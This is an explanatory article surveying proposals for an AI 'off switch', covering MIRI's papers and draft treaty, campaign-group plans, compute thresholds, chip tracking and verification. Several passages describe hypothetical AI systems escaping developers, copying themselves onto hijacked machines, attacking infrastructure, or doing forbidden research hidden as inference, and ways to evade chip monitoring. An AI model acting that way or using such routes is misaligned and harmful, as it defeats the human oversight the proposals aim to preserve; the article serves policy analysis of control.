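# Proposals for an AI off switch: how researchers, campaigners and think tanks would prepare to halt frontier AI

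## What is halt readiness, and who has proposed it?

An AI off switch is a proposed set of laws, institutions and technical controls that would let governments stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Nobody has built one. The most advanced systems, usually called frontier AI, are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. A small number of companies train them on very large numbers of specialised chips. Some researchers expect these companies to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than expert humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and fear that people would lose control of it. Others worry more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or about great powers going to war over it. Since 2023, several groups with such worries have moved from arguing for a halt to working out what it would require.

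*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the most explicit definition. It describes an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide, if that becomes necessary. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did technical research on AI safety for two decades before turning towards policy in 2023.

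### The terms

A *halt* stops the development of frontier AI, and in some plans its deployment, across many developers or countries. A *pause* is a halt meant to be temporary, lasting months or some years. Barnett and Scher see a pause mainly as a way to gain time for a longer moratorium, which could last decades and would end only when the field has good reason to think it can continue safely. *Halt readiness* means having the off switch in place without having decided to use it.

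Readiness comes in degrees. Barnett and Scher ask what the smallest useful off switch would be, such as one that works only inside the United States. They also ask whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which legal powers. These were still open research questions in 2025, and Barnett and Scher admitted that off-switch plans had no concrete design to aim at.

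A *kill switch* is much narrower. It lets one developer shut down its own running AI system. It does not affect other developers, and it may fail if the system has copied itself to computers the developer does not control. Barnett and Scher count emergency shutdown as one part of an off switch, but they think it is insufficient without the ability to maintain a halt for years.

*Pacing* means controlling when AI systems above a given capability are developed, without necessarily stopping development. A pause is the bluntest form of pacing. The term has become common since the summer of 2026, and *How to pace the US frontier* uses it in this sense. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published the paper that August.

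### Stopping now, stopping if, and being able to stop

Arguments about halting AI often conflate three claims that can be accepted or rejected separately: that we should halt AI now, that we should halt it under certain conditions, and that we should be able to halt it.

The best-known demand to stop now is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors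 would check. The signatories objected to the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, but accepted that AI development in general could continue. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs went on to train more powerful systems.

The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. It listed tracking "large pools of computational capability" as work for developers and policymakers to do in parallel with the pause, so the means of checking compliance would have become available only during the pause or after it. That may be tolerable for a six-month pause among a few companies that watch each other closely, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China accepting the same arrangement for ten years.

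The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) also belongs with the demands to stop now. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for doing it. Those are conditions for lifting the ban, which would start immediately.

A plan to halt AI only *if something happens* needs to specify what would trigger the halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a trigger for slowing AI down, rather than stopping it, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They would specify in advance the point at which automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces the next AI systems, is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, the government would give them incentives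 to move resources out of the riskiest research. Choosing a trigger is difficult. Barnett and Scher note that evidence of danger which convinces some people does not convince others, that false alarms could be costly, and that a halt which comes too late is useless. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, from April 2026, adds that there may be no recognisable warning before a catastrophe.

The claim that *we should be able to stop* leaves open what should trigger a stop. Barnett and Scher believe that a halt is necessary, but they accept that there was not enough political will for one when they wrote, so their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt." Employees of frontier AI companies made a related request on 28 July 2026, in an open letter under the name Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately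 pacing automated AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories, and stresses that the signatories did not call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request, put the number of signatories at 1,224, and also read the letter as a request to prepare. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That seems fair, since "pace" could cover anything from a short delay to a complete stop.

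A person can consistently want the ability to stop AI without wanting to use it. Fist and colleagues are close to this position. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want preparation because their preferred way of pacing would be impossible without it. People who want a stop, now or under some condition, have a more direct reason to care about readiness, because they need a way to carry out the stop.

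Proponents disagree about how much preparation is needed. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace their work with essentially no further preparation, although preparing would make the policy more effective and less costly. MIRI warns that the infrastructure could take years to build. They disagree less than it seems, because the AI Futures Project is discussing a few companies under one government, while MIRI is discussing a lasting worldwide halt.

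A person who thinks a halt would be a terrible mistake has some reason to oppose making one easy, especially when those proposing the switch expect to need it. Barnett and Scher therefore go too far when they say that the ability to stop AI should be uncontroversial. They concede that someone could abuse the power to shut down AI projects in every country for authoritarian ends, and they rely on careful design and enforcement by many countries to limit the danger. To those who doubt that AI will escape human control, they point out that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That is a decent argument for monitoring, but it gives less support to a mechanism that could stop everyone for decades.

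### Why the plans revolve around chips

Most of these plans work by controlling *compute*, the chips and processing that train and run AI systems. Barnett and Scher give the usual reasons: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, and few companies can make them. Algorithms are far harder to control, since a person can memorize one and take it across a border.

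The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes. One such operation, on numbers with a fractional part, is a FLOP. The confusingly similar FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations *per second* and describes the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two are related by

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the top speed of each chip in FLOPS, $u$ the fraction of that speed which the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite $10^{20}$ FLOPS for a cluster and $10^{25}$ FLOP for a training run as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours.

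A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute, measured in FLOP or number of chips, above which rules apply. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to testing models for dangerous abilities, because tests can only find dangers that the testers thought of. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and *algorithmic progress*, the improvement of methods, keeps lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold soon becomes too high. They propose lowering the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

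Most of the plans also depend on distinguishing *training*, which creates or improves a model, from *inference*, which runs the finished model. A halt that stops training but permits inference would let people keep using the AI they already have, and would cost far less than switching everything off. But the chips in today's data centres can do both, and the activities overlap. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could have an outside customer generate data by inference and then train on the results. A sufficiently capable model could also do forbidden AI research while its operator truthfully reports that the chips are running inference.

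Large training runs are easier to detect than small ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. But they argue that a run well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to convince the world all that time that the chips were doing something else. One of the three, the statistician William Fithian, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A cheat could not simply use fewer chips and wait, because by the formula above the same run would take at least 33 years on 1,000 chips of the same kind with no better methods. Algorithmic progress would shorten that time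 by reducing $C$, which would bring the run within reach of smaller, less visible clusters.

*Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that the others are complying. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish it from making rules and enforcing them. They compare the three to taxation, where the tax code sets the rate, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. Verification also helps the party being inspected because, as Fithian observes, it is hard to make a deal if you cannot prove that you are keeping it. Rivals who distrust each other might therefore both want a halt and still fail to agree on one.

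To verify how chips are used, inspectors have to find them and then establish what they are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes protocols for confirming that declared chips are running permitted inference rather than large-scale training. These protocols cannot detect a secret data centre. Policing inference is harder still, because inference needs comparatively few chips, and inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident.

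### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, published an early scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. It relied on developers themselves to pause. Campaigners turned to governments in 2024, when the protest movement PauseAI proposed a treaty and the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human*, and Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers, wrote what is usually called the "Pause Button" paper. Besides *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and a paper in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an international agreement.

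Proposals began to appear more often in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented its recommendations for governments as a scenario. In early October, more than two dozen academics, including Fithian and his two co-authors on the Mint article, released a working paper on a "hardwired pause".

In the table, "readiness" marks a plan to acquire the means to stop or slow AI, or to agree in advance on when to do so. "Halt" marks a plan that describes the stop or long delay itself and specifies the infrastructure for it.

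| Date | Proposal | Author and kind of body | Main idea | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Coordinated Pausing* | GovAI, research institute | Developers pause together when a model shows dangerous capabilities in tests | Readiness |
| 2024 | PauseAI proposal | PauseAI, campaign group | A treaty and an international agency stop the training of the most powerful general AI | Halt |
| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI, campaign group | Governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years | Halt |
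| 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre, campaigning nonprofit | Limits on compute keep developers from building superhuman general AI | Halt |
| 2025 | Conditional AI safety treaty | Scholefield, Martin and Barten, researchers | Auditors oversee training above a compute threshold and can order a pause | Readiness |
| May 2025 | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Barnett and Scher, MIRI, research nonprofit | Build the off switch before there is agreement to use it | Readiness |
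| 2025 | *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | MIRI, research nonprofit | Identify the technical measures that a halt would need | Readiness |
| 2025 | "Pause Button" paper | Al Ramiah and colleagues, independent researchers and campaigners | Block large training runs through chip design, tracking and law | Readiness |
| November 2025 | International agreement on superintelligence | Scher and colleagues, MIRI, research nonprofit | The US and China lead a coalition that restricts training and research | Halt |
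| July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, research group | The US and China delay superintelligence until 2040 | Halt |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of AI companies, open letter | The US government supports work on tools for pacing | Readiness, for pacing |
| August 2026 | *How to pace the US frontier* | AI Futures Project, research group | Four kinds of US regulation, the simplest a temporary pause | Readiness, for pacing |
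| August 2026 | *23 low-regret recommendations* | Fist and colleagues, think tank | Prepare now, and redirect AI research if it crosses a risk threshold | Readiness, for pacing |
| October 2026 | "Hardwired pause" | Academics at several universities | Replace chips that can train models with chips that can only run them | Halt |

Some of these labels are debatable. Al Ramiah and colleagues write with great urgency and plainly want a pause, but their paper counts as a readiness plan because it describes what a pause would require and does not assume that the political will exists. *AI 2040: Plan A* could go under pacing, since it describes itself as a way to pace the frontier. But Semafor describes it as advocacy for a temporary US-Chinese pause, and a delay as long as the one it recommends is effectively a halt.

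The "hardwired pause" only partly resembles halt readiness. Like the advocates of readiness, the three academics in Mint leave the question of whether to pause to policymakers and argue only that a pause is feasible. But governments could not install this system and then wait to see whether they needed it, because factories would stop making training-capable chips at the start of the pause, and the inference-only chips meant to sustain it would arrive while it was already under way.

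## What would MIRI's off switch consist of?

MIRI's three papers from 2025 describe the off switch in increasing detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from May, outlines it and lists the questions a designer would have to answer. A short workshop paper from July breaks the switch down into technical measures and rates how ready each one is. A draft international agreement from November gives figures for many of those measures.

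### Levels and stages

Barnett and Scher leave open who would operate the switch, though they mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. The switch would have levels that differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers, so that its operator could order less than a complete worldwide halt. If terrorists were using a model to design a pathogen, for example, officials might cut off access to that model and leave the rest of the industry running. A much wider shutdown might be needed if an AI system were acting outside its developer's control.

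A switch that worked only inside the United States would need no treaty, and stopping first would credibly show other governments that Washington takes the danger seriously. American officials could then use their country's lead in AI to negotiate a wider halt. But the lead is short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A domestic switch might not even stop all American work, since many of the leading companies have foreign subsidiaries and contractors.

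A halt would go through as many as three stages. *Acute risk mitigation* deals with an emergency already under way, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Officials would need a way to find the machines it runs on, and several independent ways to switch off a data centre in case one method fails. Governments could skip this stage by halting AI before anything went badly wrong. If they waited for an emergency, Barnett and Scher worry that they would respond with a narrow fix for it and leave the wider problem alone.

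For the *short-term pause*, governments need a list of banned activities, ways of monitoring them, and an agreed response to suspected cheating, such as sending in inspectors when a cheaper form of monitoring raises an alarm. The pause gives governments time to prepare the *long-term moratorium*, which would continue until researchers had solved the technical problems that make advanced AI dangerous. Barnett and Scher admit that nobody yet knows what all of those problems are, so it is hard to say when a moratorium should end. A switch that has to work for an unknown number of decades is much harder to design than one that has to work for six months.

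The paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions covering several possible futures. Barnett and Scher ask which parts of the switch need years of preparation and which ones governments could improvise. They ask how many chips nobody could find quickly, and how far powerful models could spread before the switch stopped working. They also ask how to protect the switch itself, since officials might use it to grab power, hackers might break into it, and a misaligned AI might turn it against other AI systems. When to use the switch is another open question, discussed in its own section below. They consider persuading decision-makers to build the switch the hardest obstacle.

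### The parts, and how ready they are

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 interventions in six groups. They grade an intervention "high" if no technological hurdle stands in the way, "medium" if using it in the real world would take significant effort, and "low" if it has no working prototype or if important aspects of it remain undefined. They grade 15 interventions high, 12 medium and 8 low.

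| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Track shipments; inspect data centres periodically; monitor data centres continuously | Concentrate chips in declared data centres | Track chips through features built into them |
| Chip manufacturing | Watch for new chip factories; verifiably shut factories down | Control equipment and materials; inspect factories | Check that new chips contain the required control features |
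| Compute monitoring | Set compute thresholds; monitor or restrict use at the data centre | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres need monitoring; make inference-only chips | Control use through chip features; control use through software; control consumer computers |
| Other monitoring | Require reports on capabilities; have outsiders evaluate models; espionage; whistleblowers | Inspect safety and security practices; place auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
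| Limiting proliferation | Give selected users controlled access; limit open release of models | Protect model weights; protect algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on specific hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Track researchers; forbid models to help with AI research | Define and ban dangerous research on algorithms; monitor researchers' work | None |

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, so keeping them secure is very important. *Open release* means publishing the weights for anyone to download.

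Fifteen of the 35 grades are high, but the grades cover only technology. Tracking the whereabouts and employers of leading AI researchers gets a high grade because it requires no invention, although a democracy might not accept it. Shutting down chip factories also gets a high grade, and would be one of the most expensive measures on the list.

Most of the high-graded measures involve sending people to a known building, collecting reports or making a rule. The eight low-graded measures mostly concern chips and models that nobody can visit. Five would check or control chips through built-in features or software, or would extend control to personal computers. Two more would make a model safer after somebody had stolen or leaked it. So a government that started now could do much about large, declared data centres but little about anything that had left them.

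The high grade for "Monitor or restrict at the datacenter level" looks generous. The category covers chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips, which are fairly simple, but it also includes working out from outside measurements what the chips are doing. Four months later, Scher and colleagues described research on verifying the use of AI chips as still nascent. MIRI's page introducing *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also calls the paper's contents preliminary thoughts, so no single grade deserves much weight.

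The parts of the off switch a government needs depend on which models already exist. Barnett and colleagues distinguish three capacities: restricting training, restricting inference, and restricting post-training, which is any further training of a finished model. If no existing model is dangerous, it may be enough to stop anyone from training a bigger one, and compute thresholds and data-centre monitoring are good tools for that. Those tools are useless against a dangerous model that somebody already has, so the authorities would have to control who runs it and for what purpose. They might also need to control post-training, because it can make a harmless model more capable with much less compute than the original training took.

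Barnett and colleagues apply their list to five plans, including those from ControlAI and Aguirre. All five need substantial control over chips, and most depend on at least one measure with a low grade. Two of the plans are the paper's own. One is a moratorium on making AI chips, which belongs with the chip-based designs discussed below, and the other shows what happens if nobody prepares.

### A halt that comes late

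*Last-minute Wake-up* is a plan for a scenario where leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done serious harm. There has been little political will so far, so a halt may well start this way.

The plan begins with an emergency in which an AI system has escaped from its developer and is attacking critical infrastructure. The authorities would first have to find the hardware it is running on, for instance by tracing its internet address. If it has reached only a few data centres, they could shut those down fairly easily. If it has spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, Barnett and colleagues think that finding it could be effectively impossible. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using large-scale cyber weapons, but they do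 not know whether any of this would work.

Much of the useful work would have to be done earlier. Cloud providers, online banks and freelance work platforms could check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an escaped system to rent computers or hire people. Stock markets and power grids could have circuit breakers to stop a failure in one place from spreading. Barnett and colleagues do not grade these emergency measures, so the table above does not show how ready they are.

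Once the emergency was over, the authorities would have to find the world's AI chips. They would already have a list if manufacturers and governments had been tracking shipments (graded high). Otherwise, officials would have to reconstruct years of sales while some owners tried to hide their chips. The authorities would then move the chips into declared data centres (medium) and send inspectors (high).

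The next step is to control what the chips do. If good verification methods exist by then, governments can let data centres keep running approved work, and society keeps most of the benefits of existing AI. If not, governments may have to switch the chips off completely. The measures with high grades cover nearly everything a complete shutdown needs. Everyone would lose much less if approved work continued, but that option depends on tools that are still immature.

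Governments would then set strict limits on training, and compute thresholds are ready to use for this. But the plan assumes that dangerous models may already exist, so governments may also have to control inference and post-training. If people have already downloaded such a model, or if better algorithms allow dangerous work on ordinary hardware, the controls may have to extend to personal computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid this, and they give the technology for it a low grade.

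Finally, the plan calls for a ban on research that would make algorithms more efficient (medium), better security for the most capable models (medium) and limits on releasing them openly (high). Limits on open release, however easy to introduce, would not affect models that are already public. A government could order every step of this plan after a disaster, but without earlier preparation it would have to switch off everyone's chips.

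### The agreement as a parts list

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off switch would let governments impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on AI if they found the political will, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Building one would not shut down all AI development, he said. He added that MIRI had started to list the switch's components by drafting a model agreement.

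The agreement goes further than preparing for a halt, because its limits on training and research apply once it is in force. A government that wanted only the ability to halt would have to adopt the articles on finding, registering and monitoring chips, and leave out the bans. Scher and colleagues later published the paper in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

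The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join, and a technical body runs the system day to day. The core of the agreement is a set of limits on training. It bans training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, requires permission for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and allows smaller runs without permission. Models that existed before the agreement may be trained further with at most $10^{23}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that had taken more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Since anyone can download the weights of many of these, the agreement cannot stop people from using them, but the limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

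These limits are low. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, at least ten times the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues treat as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$. They argue that the ceiling should be low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP more capable by the time any agreement exists.

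Before starting a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to report it, submit all the code and give supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. A university laboratory could therefore need the consent of two governments for an experiment that takes little more than a week. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

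#### Why sixteen chips?

The FLOP limits would mean little if people could train on chips that nobody was watching. The agreement therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number follows from the formula for the size of a training run. An H100 can do about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in the 8-bit number format, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. To reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, 16 of them need

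$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u} = \frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over seven days. To reach $10^{24}$ FLOP they need a hundred times as long, which is two years. An owner of unregistered chips could easily make a run that should have had permission, but an illegal run at the top limit would be painfully slow.

An obvious way round the 16-chip limit is to combine many small clusters. The agreement counts chips as a single cluster if they share a building, if fast enough connections link them, or if they work on the same job. According to MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft, the restricted areas of research include training spread over many separate locations. Progress in that area would undermine the limit.

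Under the agreement, each country has 120 days to find every covered cluster, place it in a declared facility and submit a register of locations and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. Governments do not have to take ownership of the clusters. A large data centre can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

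Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their limit of 16. They chose that limit because a higher one would let unmonitored owners train faster. To compensate for the difficulty of detection, they would also use sales records, police investigations, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It is hard to know in advance whether these measures would satisfy the US and Chinese governments about chips in each other's countries.

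Chip factories would come under similar rules. New chips would be monitored from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making chips.

#### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at declared data centres would combine several methods, such as installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning samples of the work the operator claims to have done. They could also limit the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than inference does. If these methods don't give the technical body enough assurance, the operator must turn the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

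That last rule means that governments could start the halt before anyone had perfected the technology, and that how burdensome the halt is depends largely on readiness. Scher and colleagues think that on-chip mechanisms strong enough to withstand covert tampering by a capable state are probably two to five years away. Without them, either inspectors have to be on site continuously or data centres have to shut down.

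Scher and colleagues focused on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have become much more capable since then, so the case for leaving inference mostly alone is weaker. If a model can do AI research well, inspectors need to know what it is working on, and Scher and colleagues think finding that out might become impossible.

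#### Stopping research

The most controversial part of the agreement is its ban on certain research. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The agreement's two main limits, $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, differ by a factor of 100. At that rate, a run small enough to need no permission could match one that the agreement would initially prohibit after a little over four years ($\ln 100 / \ln 3 \approx 4.2$).

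Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and a similar advance during a halt might come with very little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help. A halt meant to last decades therefore needs the research ban as well.

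According to MIRI's summary, the ban would cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that would undermine verification, including work on more efficient AI chips. Some of this research could continue under supervision. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, would remain unrestricted. The nearest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists.

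To enforce the research ban, governments would watch the people with the skills to break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Officials could interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and use ordinary intelligence work to look for secret projects. Inspectors could also find evidence in the medium-sized training runs, because an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

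This is probably the weakest part of the design. A few talented people with modest hardware could make progress that no inspector would notice until somebody used it. The estimate of the number of researchers also assumes they are human. Once AI systems can do a substantial share of the research, interviews will miss much of it, and the ban on research will depend on monitoring inference after all.

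#### What the agreement gives up

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would destroy the chips. They acknowledge that a country that openly broke their own agreement could quickly start a dangerous project with its existing chips. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep the AI services they already have. Concentrating the chips in known places offsets some of the risk by making them easier to disable. Their agreement allows sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

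Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the full arrangement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They did not expect that to happen, and proposed reaching it in steps. In MIRI's description, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would track chips and research at home, and they would start developing verification methods. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree to binding limits only after testing verification together.

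The early steps are the closest MIRI's work comes to a plan for building the off switch. They would give both countries chip registers, working contacts and tested methods before either had stopped anything. They would also make the 120-day deadline more believable, because much of the searching would be done before the 120 days began.

### Should sceptics want it too?

Barnett and Scher argue that the off switch would also serve people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction. They rate four strategies on the risks of misuse, war and authoritarian rule as well as loss of control, so readers can check the argument against the ratings. The strategies are the off switch and halt, a US national project to build superintelligence first, a continuation of today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

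Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under the off switch, but they give the same rating to the national project and the standoff. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists needs good security for model weights, limits on open release and a way to shut down a system in an emergency. A worldwide ceiling on training would also help, but it is a drastic way to keep models away from terrorists if access controls would be enough.

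The argument is stronger for somebody who worries about war. The off switch is the only one of the four strategies with a low rating for that risk, because two rivals who can check each other's data centres have less reason to fear a surprise. This person might still hesitate over an agreement that permits attacks on data centres, although Scher and colleagues would answer that frightened states may launch such attacks with or without an agreement.

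The case for the off switch is weakest for people who fear concentrated power. Barnett and Scher give it a medium rating for the risk of lasting authoritarian rule, no better than the rating for light regulation. Yet Scher and colleagues claim that the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarian risk than their agreement, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. The two papers are compatible if light regulation soon gives way to something worse, as MIRI expects. But Scher and colleagues' argument depends on superintelligence arriving and on somebody being able to control it. A person who doubts that superintelligence is near will think the off switch would definitely increase government surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

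Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify action, since no other industry tolerates a risk close to that. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at every task. That share is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and the argument is weaker at lower probabilities.

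The broad coalition that Barnett and Scher hope for could split over the measures they care about most. Sceptics who agree to chip tracking and emergency shutdown may still refuse a research ban or a long halt.

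## What do the campaign groups' treaty plans require?

MIRI worked out what a worldwide halt would need before drafting a treaty to provide it. Campaign groups, and researchers who share their aims, have mostly started with the treaty. Their plans share many parts, such as chip registers and data-centre inspections, but differ on whether governments should build those parts before they forbid anything. ControlAI and PauseAI would ban dangerous AI as soon as governments pass a law or sign a treaty. Anthony Aguirre would start with a limit set above the largest training runs of the time. The conditional AI safety treaty and the "Pause Button" paper would have governments build the shared parts first.

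### Bans from the first day

Miotti (2023), who now runs ControlAI, proposed a forerunner of its plan in a short draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would ban the development of any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of compute. Governments would also prepare and test emergency plans, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers, promise not to start an arms race and negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the proposed cap as $10^{21}$ FLOP, with a review in Geneva at least once a year. That cap is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

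Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport followed this in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. They wanted countries to coordinate the response because they saw dangers in one country imposing it on the rest.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, sets out the national side of the scheme. Several countries already have AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. ControlAI would turn them into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a *training licence* for any training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting a system down. A data centre or cloud provider would need a *compute licence* above $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, roughly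 the speed of 50 H100 chips, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. An *application licence* would cover products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

With these two compute thresholds, a regulator would normally know about the hardware before anybody could use it for a run that needed a training licence. A cluster just small enough to escape the compute licence would need more than three years at full speed to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold for a training licence.

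The halt comes from four prohibitions, which apply to models of any size. AI systems must not surpass human intelligence at general tasks. They must not break out of their designated environment, and the regulator could forbid access to outside systems even if the developer had authorised it. Developers must not build a system without a *safety case*, a structured argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. And AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems. The regulator could take away an offender's licences, delete its systems and prosecute it. A board attached to the regulator could order the shutdown of a model or an application.

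A government could run the licensing system for years without halting anything, since the prohibitions stop developers only when their models reach certain capabilities. These prohibitions are difficult to enforce, because nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until somebody has trained it. The ban on AI improving AI is easier to apply in advance, but it would rule out useful work. Taken literally, it would stop an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix a bug in training code. It would also prohibit methods in which one model writes or grades another's training data.

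In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson (2025) reviewed the plan's six policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities and too few incentives for countries to sign. Giftson also criticised the licensing framework as inequitable and found no planning for rare, extreme events. The shortage of incentives seems to me the most serious problem for a treaty, because its licensing rules would not apply in countries that have not joined.

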